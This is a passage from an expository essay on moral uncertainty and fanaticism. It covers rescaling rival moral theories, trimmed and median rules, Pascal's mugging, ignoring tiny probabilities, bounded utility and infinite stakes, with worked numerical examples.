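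But My Favourite Theory also ignores stakes when they seem to matter, as in the case of the doctor with one vial and two patients. A person whose favourite theory has a credence of only 10 per cent could have to choose an option she is 90 per cent sure is much worse than another. Greaves and Ord add that the rule gives her no reason to find out what the other theories recommend, even if she thinks they are almost as likely as her favourite. Gustafsson himself later argued that following the rule through a series of choices can turn out worse according to every theory the person takes seriously.

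My Favourite Theory would require the director to save the 1,000 people alive today, since she is 99 per cent sure of presentism. If her credence in the total view rose to 51 per cent, she would have to fund the distant option, even if she thought that neglecting present people might be a terrible wrong. The size of the future could no longer outweigh her favourite theory, but a small change in credence could reverse her decision.

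## Rescaling moral theories so that none dominates

My Favourite Theory stops high-stakes theories from dominating a decision, but only by ignoring every theory except the most likely one. A person can instead keep the expected choiceworthiness rule and normalise the theories before averaging, which means rescaling each theory's values so that all the theories have the same spread by some statistical measure. A theory's influence then depends on her credence in it and no longer on how large its numbers are.

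In *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) aim to satisfy what they call the principle of equal say, which holds that if a person has equal credence in two theories, the theories should have equal influence over what she does. They think other ways of setting the scale tend to favour some theories from the start. For example, matching the total and average views on one-person worlds favours the total view, as in Hedden's population case, while matching them on worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants would let the average view decide almost everything. They also imagine someone 99.9999 per cent sure of utilitarianism who gives the rest of her credence to a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If the two views put the same value on a life, she should not lie even to save billions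 of people.

One objection to rescaling is that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly, so if little is at stake on some theory, perhaps we should represent it that way. The strength of this objection depends on why someone rescales. Someone who thinks the stakes on two theories have no true ratio still needs some scale, and giving the theories equal say is a reasonable way to choose one. But the foundation director can already compare presentism with the total view, and rescaling would override that comparison.

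### Two ways to rescale

Range normalisation gives each theory's best option a score of 1 and its worst a score of 0. Ted Lockhart proposed a version of it in his 2000 book. If c(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A on a theory, the rescaled score is

R(A) = (c(A) − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Variance normalisation uses the mean of the theory's scores, m, and their standard deviation, s:

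V(A) = (c(A) − m) / s

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. After this rescaling, every theory has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Both methods favour the family in the lottery winner's case, where the charity originally won by 424 to 40. After range normalisation, the charity scores 1 on the impartial theory and 0 on the family theory, and the family scores the reverse. The expected scores are 0.4 for the charity and 0.6 for the family. Variance normalisation gives 1 to the option a theory prefers and −1 to the other, so the expected scores are −0.2 for the charity and 0.2 for the family. With only two options, either method picks the one that is more likely to be right. The director would therefore save the 1,000 people, however many minds the distant future might contain.

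With more options, the methods can disagree. Suppose a charity has promised to build a clinic, and its manager then learns that the money would save more lives if spent on vaccines elsewhere. She has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that counts only lives saved and 0.4 in one that counts only whether the charity keeps its promise.

| Option | Lives theory | Promise theory | Expected score, range | Expected score, variance |
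|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy vaccines | 10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Build the clinic | 5 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Build a cheaper clinic | 4 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.20 |

Range normalisation favours the clinic, while variance normalisation favours the vaccines. On the range scale, the five extra lives are worth 0.5 and the promise is worth 1. On the variance scale, they are worth 1.4 and 2, so the lives count for more relative to the promise. The promise theory puts every option at one extreme or the other, which makes its standard deviation as large as it can be for a given range. Range normalisation doesn't adjust for this, so it gives extra influence to theories that sort options into permitted and forbidden.

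### The case for variance

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord think this bias is a serious fault. In their example, a woman has 1 per cent credence in an absolute ban on lying and the rest in a form of utilitarianism on which nothing can be better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. If she applies range normalisation to all possible options, lying is as bad on the first theory as going from the best possible world to the worst is on the second. She should then tell the truth, even if her credence in the ban were only 0.000001 per cent. The utilitarian range spans the equivalent of about 20 billion lives, so at a credence of one in a hundred million, the lie counts for as much as 200 lives.

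Amartya Sen suggested a rule that amounts to equalising the gap between the mean and the worst option, and Andrew Sepielli mentioned the gap between the mean and the best. Both proposals do badly with theories that are mirror images of each other. Suppose that on one theory a few options are terrible and the rest are about equally good, and that a second theory reverses these values, so that a few options are wonderful. The two theories should presumably have equal influence, but either proposal gives one of them more than the other.

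The main argument for variance is geometric. With two options, we can plot a theory as a point whose coordinates are the scores it gives them. Theories that score both options equally lie on a diagonal line and have no influence on the choice, so a theory's distance from that line is a natural measure of its influence. A theory that scores the options 3 and 4 lies close to the line, and one that scores them −4 and 1 lies five times as far away. The same construction works for any finite number of options, and theories at equal distances from the line have equal variance.

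This result assumes straight-line distance. If we instead add the differences along each axis, equal distance means an equal average gap between the options and the median option. If we count only the largest difference, equal distance means equal range, so the argument can also support the method that did badly in the case of the murderer.

A second argument borrows the idea of voting power, the chance that one extra vote changes the result of an election. Suppose we know nothing about how a person divides her credence, and add a tiny amount to one theory. We could require this to be equally likely to change her decision whichever theory we choose. This requirement leads us to equalise the average gap between pairs of options. But changing a decision about a million deaths matters more than changing one about a pinprick. If we instead equalise the expected improvement by each theory's own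 standards, we get variance normalisation. It is the only method that both arguments can support, and MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord tentatively conclude that it is the best of its kind. They do not try to show that anyone should rescale theories at all.

### When the scale depends on the options

The simplest version rescales each theory's scores over the options available in a given decision. Adding an option that nobody would choose can then change which of the others is best. For example, this could happen if the lottery winner realises that he could also burn the money, which scores 0 on both theories.

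| Option | Impartial theory (0.4) | Family theory (0.6) | Expected score, range | Expected score, variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give to charity | 1000 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Give to family | 10 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Burn the money | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.09 |

The charity now ranks first under both methods. The gap between the charity and the family used to span the family theory's whole scale, and now spans only a third of it. The new verdict may even be the better one, because it reflects how little is at stake between those two options on the family theory. But burning the money was always an option, and what the winner should do with it can't depend on whether he remembered to list that option.

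Comparing options two at a time can also produce a cycle of preferences. MacAskill and colleagues describe Jason, a manager with three job applicants: a single mother with no other prospects, a graduate with the best qualifications, and a man from a poor background. He has 30 per cent credence in a theory that ranks them in that order, 30 per cent in one that ranks them graduate, man, mother, and 40 per cent in one that ranks them man, mother, graduate. If only two of them apply, the one a theory ranks higher scores 1 on that theory and the other scores 0. Weighted by Jason's credences, the mother then beats the graduate by 0.7 to 0.3, the graduate beats the man by 0.6 to 0.4, and the man beats the mother by 0.7 to 0.3. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord use a case with the same structure to prove that every method that rescales within each decision produces such cycles.

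### A plan that every theory ranks as worse

*Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a more damaging case. Someone has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories. She knows that a philosopher has just published a strong argument for one of them, but not which one. Once she reads it, her credence in the theory it supports will rise to, say, 0.6. She will then have to choose between a compromise that scores 4 on both theories and a partisan option that scores 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other.

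| New argument supports | Option | First theory | Second theory | Expected score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First theory | Partisan | 5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| First theory | Compromise | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Second theory | Partisan | 1 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Second theory | Compromise | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |

Each choice has only two options, so range normalisation gives the better one 1 and the other 0. The partisan option wins whatever she reads, so she plans to take it. The table uses range normalisation, but variance normalisation gives the same verdicts.

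If the first theory is true, then before she reads anything, her own credences imply a 60 per cent chance that the new argument will support it, because arguments tend to favour the truth. The plan's expected value on that theory is therefore 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always compromising is worth 4. By symmetry, the figures are the same if the second theory is true. So she follows a plan that she knows in advance is worse than another on every theory she takes seriously. The same happens whenever the new argument shifts her credence by less than 25 percentage points.

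This objection doesn't depend on comparing stakes across theories, because each comparison of plans assumes that one theory is true. It also applies to My Favourite Theory and to the Borda rule, which MacAskill and colleagues recommend for theories that only rank options. Under each theory, the Borda rule scores an option by the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it, then averages these scores across theories.

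The stakes in this example depend on which argument she reads, which may seem contrived. In a longer version that Gustafsson gives, a separate random event settles the stakes, and the recommended plan scores 5.3 on each theory, against 6 for always compromising. Another reply is that she should choose the best plan at the start and stick to it. She would then compromise, but she would have to disregard what she has since learned about morality, and it is unclear why she should still act on her earlier credences.

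She could also rescale over all four plans available at the start. Their values run from 2.8 to 4.6 on each theory, so a point counts the same on both, and compromising comes out best. But what she should do after reading the argument would then depend on options she can no longer take.

All these cases go wrong because the exchange rate between the theories changes from one decision to the next. Following the expected choiceworthiness rule with a fixed rate never leads to a plan that is worse than an alternative on every theory, even if the rate is arbitrary. Gustafsson doubts that any rate has a good justification, but thinks the rule might still be the best available because it avoids such plans.

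### Rescaling over all possible options

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord would keep the rate fixed by rescaling each theory once, over every decision a person might face. This removes the cycles and lets the stakes on a theory differ between decisions, so whether to tell a lie can matter a great deal on Kant's theory and hardly at all on a utilitarian one. But Baker notes that the book MacAskill and Ord published with Bykvist in the same year tentatively favours rescaling over only the available options.

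On the total view, there is no best or worst possible option, since a world can always contain more happy or more miserable people. The range is therefore infinite. The variance can be finite, but only if we give each possible option a weight, much like a probability, and make the weights of extreme options small enough. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that these weights be the credences a person would have about her options before seeing any evidence.

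Tiny changes in these weights can greatly change a theory's influence. An option with weight p whose value differs from the mean by D adds p × D² to the variance. Suppose the standard deviation on the total view would otherwise be a million lives. If an option with a weight of one in a trillion involves 10³⁰ lives, as in Newberry's digital Solar System, that option alone raises the standard deviation to about 10²⁴ lives. The total view's influence on every other decision then falls by a factor of 10¹⁸. Nobody has supplied weights that could settle how much influence the total view should have.

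Gustafsson finds it implausible that what a person should do now depends on credences she had before seeing any evidence. He cites the economist Marcus Pivato, who complains that the proposal gives no justification for the weights. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord say they are describing what makes a choice correct, and a correct standard need not be easy to apply. That distinction is fair, but the director still has no way to find out which option is best by that standard.

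Fixing the exchange rate over all possible decisions also brings swamping back, because Greaves and Ord's result holds at any rate that does not vary with the size of the population. Suppose that, measured in lives, the values of options vary a million times as much on the total view as on a person-affecting view. After rescaling, a life on the total view counts for a millionth as much as a life on the person-affecting view. The table applies this rescaling to Greaves and Ord's two examples and gives the credence in the total view needed for it to prevail.

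| Decision | Ratio of stakes before | Credence needed before | Ratio of stakes after | Credence needed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering extinction risk | 99 | 1% | 0.0001 | 99.99% |
| Settling space | 100 million | 0.000001% | 100 | 1% |

The person-affecting view now prevails in the extinction case unless she is almost certain that it is false. In the settlement case, a credence of 1 per cent in the total view is still enough for that view to prevail, and a larger future would lower that threshold. Greaves and Ord accept that whether real populations are large enough for swamping depends partly on how one compares theories, but they think it very plausible that some are.

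Rescaling can rule out swamping altogether only if the exchange rate between theories changes with each decision, which means accepting the cycles and self-defeating plans.

### Lost sensitivity to stakes

Baker objects that rescaling discards what made the expected choiceworthiness rule attractive. He imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of what we owe the poor and in Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski*, which teaches that life is short and people should take it easy. Surely she should put far more of her time and money into helping others than into bowling and drinking white Russians. But rescaling the two views gives them equal influence.

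This is right about differences between theories, but rescaling still preserves differences within each theory, which My Favourite Theory ignores. Susan, the doctor with one vial of medicine, was torn between a view on which the chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and one on which it counts fully. After range normalisation, splitting the vial scores 0.98 on the first view and 0.96 on the second, an average of 0.97. Giving it all to either patient averages 0.5. So she would still split the vial, which is nearly the best option on both views.

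Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, tries to keep more of the sensitivity to stakes by giving each theory the same number of points to divide among the options in proportion to their value. With 100 points, the impartial theory gives the lottery winner's charity 99 and his family 1, while the family theory gives the charity 40 and his family 60. The charity wins by about 64 to 36, because the family theory spreads its points more evenly.

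But the result depends on each theory's zero point. Adding 2,000 to both scores on the impartial theory leaves the difference between the options unchanged, yet that theory's points would then split about 60 to 40, and the family would win by 52 to 48. Most moral theories have no natural zero for the choiceworthiness of an act, so the method needs a further rule to set one. If that rule sets the worst option to zero, the method is the same as range normalisation in a choice between two options.

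### Dropping extreme theories

Another approach keeps the theories' values as they are and changes how a person averages them. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) assume that all theories share a scale, so their rules don't help someone who thinks the theories can't be compared. Their example is a firefighting robot that can enter only one of two burning rooms. One room contains one collapsed person, and the other has an even chance of containing four people.

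| Option | Utilitarian theory (0.99) | Duty-based theory (0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The expected choiceworthiness rule sends the robot to the right, although the theory that favours this has a credence of only 1 per cent.

Szabo and colleagues use such cases to define fanaticism as a property of decision rules. They call a group of theories dominant if the rule ranks the options as it would if those were the only theories, but would rank them differently if the remaining theories were the only ones. A rule is k-fanatical if, for any initial set of theories and options, we can add a dominant group of theories whose combined credence is at most k. A rule is Pascalian if it is k-fanatical for every k above zero. They prove that the expected choiceworthiness rule is Pascalian, because a theory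 with any credence above zero can dominate if its stakes are high enough.

They propose two alternatives. For each option, a trimmed mean drops the theories that score it lowest, up to a combined credence of k, and those that score it highest, up to the same limit. It then averages the remaining scores. With k at 0.1, the robot drops the duty-based theory and goes left. They prove that this rule is never fanatical at credences up to k but always fanatical at higher ones. The second alternative, the highest median, ranks options by their middle score, with half the credence on either side. It is not fanatical at any credence below one half.

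The median achieves this by being much less sensitive to stakes. Any theory with more than half the credence decides everything, which the paper concedes may be a serious drawback. When Susan thinks her two views equally likely, the median favours splitting the vial. If her credence that chimpanzees count for nothing rises to 51 per cent, it favours giving the whole vial to the human patient, despite a 49 per cent chance that this is a grave wrong. Szabo and colleagues suggest that a trimmed mean with a moderate k is probably the best compromise.

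Their version of the trimmed mean is also flawed, because it can drop different theories for different options. Suppose k is 0.1 and three theories score two options as follows.

| Option | First theory (0.10) | Second theory (0.15) | Third theory (0.75) | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −90 | −100 | 0 | −24 |
| B | −200 | −101 | −1 | about −18 |

Option A is better on all three theories, but B has the higher trimmed mean. Trimming removes B's lowest score, which comes from the first theory, because the credence in that theory is small enough. None of A's scores is dropped, because its lowest comes from the second theory, whose credence is slightly too large. Szabo and Modgil (2025) prove in *Accounting for Context* that the expected choiceworthiness rule can also go against a unanimous preference if a person's credence in a theory can vary with the option she is assessing.

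Removing exactly a tenth of the credence from each end, splitting a theory's credence where necessary, would avoid the problem, but it would do little to limit high-stakes theories whose credence is above the cut-off. On the foundation director's figures, the distant option is worth ten million lives on the total view and nothing on presentism. She would save the 1,000 people if her credence in the total view were 10 per cent or less, but would switch to the distant option once her credence passed about 10.01 per cent.

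## Tiny probabilities of enormous value

Rescaling and trimming limit the influence of moral theories that a person thinks unlikely, but they don't address actions that are unlikely to work. Even if the foundation director were certain of the total view and certain that digital minds matter as much as people, her distant project would have only one chance in a trillion of making a difference. It would still have the higher expected value, by 100 million lives to 1,000, so premise 5 of the argument about distant minds implies that she should fund it.

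The philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment "Pascal's mugging" shows why that premise troubles people. A mugger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to repay you with an astronomical amount of value. You are almost sure he is lying. But he can always name a larger reward, and unless your credence in his story falls as fast as the reward grows, handing over the wallet will eventually have the higher expected value.

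*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) gives a moral version called Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A donor has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. One would distribute bed nets and would certainly save one life. The other would fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, positronium computers could one day run infinitely many blissful lives. The chance that the donation brings this about might be 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. The research still has the higher expected value. A finite number of lives could also be enough, since at that probability 10¹⁰¹ lives are worth ten in expectation.

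Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the claim that any sure thing is worse than a gamble with a large enough prize, however unlikely the prize is. Formally, for every probability ε above zero and every finite value v, there is a finite value V such that an ε chance of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. "Nothing" here means the baseline, which may already contain billions of happy people.

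### The case for accepting fanaticism

Most people find the claim absurd. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm was no worse than a safe one. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, answers that his conviction against fanaticism grows stronger the more he reflects on it. The experiments also point to a fairly specific mistake, treating 1 per cent as zero, so they are weak evidence about a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

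Wilkinson makes four arguments without assuming that expected value is the right guide. The first starts from the claim that a 99.9999 per cent chance of saving 10 billion lives seems better than saving one life for certain. Multiplying that chance by 0.999999 again, in return for a vastly larger number of lives, seems better still. After about 230 million such trades, the chance of saving anyone is below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. If each trade is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the final gamble is better than saving one life for certain.

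Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* uses this kind of sequence to show that every theory of risky choice has one of three unattractive features. On a reckless theory, a person should accept every trade, and so give up any sure good for a minute chance of something enormous. On a timid theory, a person may refuse one of the trades, and so pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The remaining theories violate transitivity. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds, in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), that people can stop using decision theory when the values become huge. That is reasonable for a deathbed puzzle about tickets from God, but it doesn't help the director, who still has to decide where to put the money.

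Timidity looks like the least objectionable of the three options, and Wilkinson concedes that the first argument alone might not persuade someone who prefers it. His second argument makes timidity harder to accept. Suppose that no prize at odds of one in a trillion is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. If some prize at those odds is better than saving one life for certain, then multiplying every value in that comparison by 1,000 gives a gamble with the same structure that loses, so the ranking depends on the scale of the numbers. If no prize at those odds is better than saving one life, and the same holds for any sure benefit, however slight, then somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty there are two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than a moment of mild pleasure at the higher one.

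The other two arguments use stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. The principle does not rank one extra life for certain against a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous number of lives, because the sure option is more likely to produce at least one life and the gamble is more likely to produce at least a thousand.

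But on the total view, the value of an outcome includes everything that ever happens, and the donor is unsure how much value the past contains. The sure life determines whether the total reaches a given target only if the rest of history falls short by less than one life. The gamble does so if it pays off and history falls short by any amount up to the size of the prize. Suppose the donor's uncertainty about history follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very fat tails, with half the probability within two million lives of the middle. If the target is the middle of the curve, the sure life makes the difference with a probability of about 1.6 in 10 million, and the gamble with about 5 in 10 million. With a large enough prize, the gamble gives a higher probability of reaching the target wherever it is set, so it stochastically dominates the sure life.

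Someone who rejects fanaticism therefore has to let her judgment depend on her uncertainty about, say, how well the ancient Egyptians lived, although nothing she does can affect them. Wilkinson calls this the Egyptology Objection. In his fourth argument, the Indology Objection, the donor is unsure about the ancient Indus Valley but could find out through years of research. Whatever she found, she would prefer saving one life for certain, but until she does the research, she has to prefer the gamble.

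Fanatics have a similar problem. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize starts at 2 and doubles with every extra toss. The expected value is 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which is infinite, so a person who follows expected value prefers the game to any finite prize. Whatever she wins will be finite, so she would then pay to swap it for a new game. That leaves her with the same gamble she started with, minus the payment. In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, Kosonen lists vulnerability to this exploitation among the arguments against fanaticism, along with a result that stochastic dominance, combined with a principle much like the one behind the Indology Objection, implies that fanaticism is false.

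Wilkinson's arguments show that rejecting fanaticism has unwelcome consequences, but accepting it has consequences of the same kind. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, finds that a blanket rejection conflicts with three modest principles, which are that preferences should not be circular, that a weak form of dominance holds, and that any outcome could be better or worse. According to a summary of the paper, he thinks sceptics should instead say that neither the sure thing nor the gamble is required, because a reasonable person's preferences can leave the two unranked.

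### Ignoring small probabilities

The most direct way to avoid the problem is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed this, and Bradley Monton has defended it recently. Monton starts from the usual reason for maximising expected value, that it gives the best results in the long run, and objects that human lives are short. Someone who took a one-in-a-trillion gamble every second for eighty years would have only about a 0.25% chance of ever winning. If she cares how her life actually goes, the long-run average gives her little reason to take such gambles.

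Wilkinson thinks this is a good point about self-interest but a weaker one about morality, because how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people. If they all take good long shots, some will succeed. That seems right for gambles that succeed or fail independently, such as speculative medical research. It helps less with human extinction, because a million donors who each try to prevent it are all gambling on the same event. Successes elsewhere won't make up for most of their failed gambles unless, as Wilkinson suggests, the universe contains a great many other agents making such choices.

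Nicholas Smith offers a different defence of ignoring tiny probabilities. He argues that nobody can assign perfectly precise probabilities, so a sensible decision rule must tolerate small errors, including treating a tiny probability as zero. Wilkinson objects that a rule for ignoring probabilities below some threshold ε would need the same tolerance. It would then also permit a person to ignore probabilities below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all of them.

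Discounting also has trouble with ordinary risks. Baker reports an objection from Yoaav Isaacs about a gamble that offers a near-certain penny and a tiny chance of doom. The discounter treats it as a free penny. If she ignores probabilities below one in a million, she would accept ten million such gambles in turn, each with an independent one-in-ten-million chance of killing her, and have a 63 per cent chance of dying. Kosonen argues that discounters either violate dominance or let others drain their money through a series of trades. They violate dominance if, for example, an option gains a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a million lives, with nothing else changed, and they don't consider it better. Pietro Cibinel also argues that discounting either fails to avoid fanaticism or leads to cyclic preferences.

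These are serious objections to applying a fixed threshold in every decision. They are less troubling for someone who ignores tiny probabilities only to save time and would count them once they add up. But that person has no principled reason to ignore the director's one-in-a-trillion probability.

### Letting background uncertainty draw the line

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) tries to avoid picking a threshold. He proposes that a person must choose one option over another only if it stochastically dominates the other once her uncertainty about the rest of the world is included. On its own, stochastic dominance is very permissive because it seldom ranks a risky option against a safe one. Background uncertainty makes it much stricter. Anyone who cares about the total value in the world is very unsure what that total is, and this uncertainty makes many ordinary gambles with higher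 expected value compulsory. Gambles that rely on extremely small probabilities are much less likely to be compulsory.

Tarsney is addressing gambles based on Bostrom's estimate that the future might hold 10⁵² lives. Taken at face value, that estimate makes a 10⁻³⁰ chance of securing this future worth 10²² lives. Tarsney's rule is meant to let people take or decline such a gamble without being irrational.

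How low the probability can go before expected value stops being binding depends on how uncertain a person is. Wilkinson reads Tarsney's argument as making expected value binding at probabilities down to at least one in a billion, and probably much lower. If the person's uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, he says, expected value is binding whenever the width of the curve is at least the sure benefit divided by the probability of the prize. For a director who is certain of the total view and of the value of digital minds, that width is 1,000 divided by 10⁻¹², or 10¹⁵ lives. Someone who takes seriously the possibility of inhabited planets in other galaxies could easily be that uncertain. On those assumptions, the rule would require the director to take the gamble, which had seemed optional.

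The rule also makes the director's obligations depend on her uncertainty about distant planets, a dependence Wilkinson finds absurd. If astronomers resolved that uncertainty, she could go back to saving the 1,000. Tarsney accepts this and argues that it is less strange than it looks. The rule's cutoff is at least principled, unlike the discounter's threshold.

### Capping how much the stakes can count

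Economists have often preferred to count every probability, however small, and limit the values instead. With a bounded utility function, extra value counts for less and less, and the total never passes a ceiling. On the director's original credences, her project has a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of both succeeding and mattering morally, so any ceiling below 10¹⁸ lives makes saving the 1,000 people the better option.

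The drawback is that the past matters again, and more directly. Take the utility function 100 × tanh(x/100), where x is the total value in the world. It is almost a straight line at first and then flattens out, so utility never exceeds 100. Compare a sure gain of 10 with a 50% chance of gaining 21. If the world otherwise contains nothing of value, the gamble is better, adding 10.3 units of utility on average against 10.0 for the sure gain. If the world already contains 100 units of value, the sure gain is better, adding 3.9 against 3.8 for the gamble. Which option is better can therefore depend on how much value there was in lives that ended long ago.

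Moral uncertainty adds a further difficulty because some moral theories, such as the total view, set no upper limit on value. Baker quotes Monton's remark that one can always add more "sweet little orphans" to the calculation, and that their wellbeing matters as much as everyone else's. Anyone who gives the total view any credence cannot claim that every theory she takes seriously has such a limit.

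She can, however, apply her own ceiling to the choiceworthiness scores the theories assign. Baker tests this on his earlier example, with a credence of 0.99999 in the moderate theory and 0.00001 in the high-stakes one. The arrows show how each score changes when he applies the same tanh function, this time to choiceworthiness.

| Option | Moderate theory | High-stakes theory | Expected choiceworthiness | Expected utility |
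|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 → 9.97 | 5 → 5 | 10 | 9.97 |
| Second | 5 → 5 | 1,000,000 → 100 | 15 | 5 |

The ceiling reverses the verdict. The moderate theory now wins easily, and it would win even if the other theory's stakes were infinite.

Baker's next case shows a drawback of the ceiling. A person has a credence of 0.49 in a theory on which the first option is better by 100,000, and 0.51 in a theory on which the second is better by 10,000. The first option has a much higher expected choiceworthiness, 49,000 against 5,100. But 100,000 and 10,000 are both so far above the ceiling that the function turns each into 100. This removes the tenfold difference in stakes, so the second option wins by 51 to 49.

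Raising the ceiling to a million corrects that verdict, and the first option wins. But it also brings the swamping back in the previous case, where the second option would now win by about 12.6 to 10. A ceiling of 100,000 works in both cases, but if the stakes in this case were a thousand times larger, the same mistake would return. Any ceiling will be too low for some decisions, and we can't tell from a moral theory where to set it.

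Other ways of being cautious do no better. Lara Buchak's theory of risk allows a person to give less weight to improbable gains, for example by squaring their probabilities, so that an even chance of 10 units is worth 2.5 instead of 5. In Baker's first case, this reduces the weight of the high-stakes theory from one in 100,000 to one in 10 billion, and the moderate theory outweighs it. If the stakes rise from a million to 100 billion, the high-stakes theory outweighs the moderate one again. Only giving the high-stakes theory zero weight would prevent this, which is a return to discounting.

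A more recent proposal allows people to disregard whatever they know to be false. This may let us ignore the mugger, since we plausibly know that he has no magic powers, but Baker doubts that it lets us ignore high-stakes moral theories. He thinks nobody knows that the total view is false, that amplified versions of familiar theories are false, or that no act is absolutely forbidden. This seems right about the total view, which some informed people accept after long reflection. The foundation director is 99 per cent sure that the total view is false, but she would hardly say that she knows it is.

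### Uncertainty about the rule itself

Suppose a person settles on a cap on value. She should presumably be unsure whether any cap is correct, for much the same reasons that she was unsure about morality. Baker asks what she should do then. In his first example, the uncapped rule gives the two options scores of 10 and 15, while the capped rule gives them 9.97 and 5. If she averages these scores, weighted by her credence in each rule, the second option wins when her credence in the uncapped rule is above about 49.85%.

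If the stakes under the high-stakes theory are a billion units instead of a million, the uncapped rule scores the second option at about 10,005, while the capped rule still gives it 5. A credence of 0.0005 in the uncapped rule is then enough to decide between the options. The cap stopped the high-stakes theory from swamping her choice between moral theories, but the same swamping now occurs in her choice between decision rules. She could add another cap at this level, but she would then face the same question about that cap.

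The calculation assumes that a unit of expected choiceworthiness is worth the same as a unit of capped utility, which is at least as doubtful as any comparison between moral theories. Baker presents the calculation as a worry rather than a proof, because there is no agreed theory of how to act when unsure which decision theory is right. Externalism about decision theory, the view that a person ought to follow the correct decision theory whatever she believes, would stop the regress. But an externalist about decision theory needs to explain why her doubts about morality deserve different treatment, and Baker does not provide that explanation.

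In December 2025 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, turned the regress into a positive argument. Imagine someone who divides her credence equally among four views. On the first, value has no upper limit and she should maximise its expectation, which makes her a fanatic. The other three limit value, ignore small probabilities, or do both. She then ranks three offers:

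- 50,000 units of value if a view that limits value is true
- 500 billion units if the fanatical view is true
- a minute chance of infinite value if the fanatical view is true

The second offer seems better than the first, because its reward is equally likely and ten million times as large. The third seems better than the second, because both give a reward only if fanaticism is true, and if it is, a tiny chance of an infinite reward is worth more. By transitivity, the third is better than the first, so she should act like a fanatic even though she is 75 per cent sure that fanaticism is false.

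Michael O'Connor replied in the comments that this treats value like money, as something every theory counts in the same units. Bentham's Bulldog answered that the argument doesn't need an exact exchange rate, only a pair of outcomes where the better one clearly matters more if fanaticism is true than the other does if its rival is true. That is a fair answer if such a pair exists, and one often will when the views differ only about risk.

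The argument has real force for people who are torn about fanaticism, but little for people who are confident that it is wrong. With a credence of one quarter, the step from the first offer to the second involves no small probabilities, and a non-fanatic can accept it. Bentham's Bulldog says the same logic holds at a credence of one in 10 billion. But at that credence, she would have to give up a near-certain 50,000 units for a one-in-10-billion chance of something much larger. Non-fanatics refuse exactly this kind of trade, so the argument assumes its conclusion.

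### Infinite stakes

Some moral theories seem to place infinite weight on a single act. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He has 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in an absolute ban on lying. If breaking the ban is infinitely bad, any credence in the ban above zero makes the expected choiceworthiness of lying minus infinity.

Doug should also give a little credence to a view on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong, so both options have an expected value of minus infinity. If he also gives some credence to views on which each option is infinitely good, neither option has a defined expected value. The same is true of everything anyone might do, so MacAskill and colleagues say that the problem "simply breaks" the expected choiceworthiness rule. They reject the suggestion that Doug should have zero credence in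 such views, because he would have to be certain that nothing could ever change his mind, not even a convincing voice from heaven.

One repair is to choose the option for which the chance of an infinitely good result most exceeds the chance of an infinitely bad one. Another uses number systems in which half of infinity is less than the whole. Baker points out that both restore comparisons only by letting infinite stakes determine every choice. Anyone who accepted this would have to make studying high-stakes theories their first priority, and would soon have to study comparative religion and mysticism to look for larger infinities.

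MacAskill and colleagues suggest two less drastic treatments. An absolute ban on lying may only rank acts, without implying that lying is infinitely worse than anything else. Doug can then use the Borda rule. Alternatively, he can be uncertain how the two theories compare. Perhaps they agree about how bad a lie is, and the ban treats saving lives as infinitely less important than utilitarianism does. If he has even a ninety-ninth as much credence in that version of utilitarianism as in the ban, he should lie. This gives the intuitive answer for Doug, but it relies on setting one infinite value against another, and one could just as easily describe a version of the ban that outweighed both.

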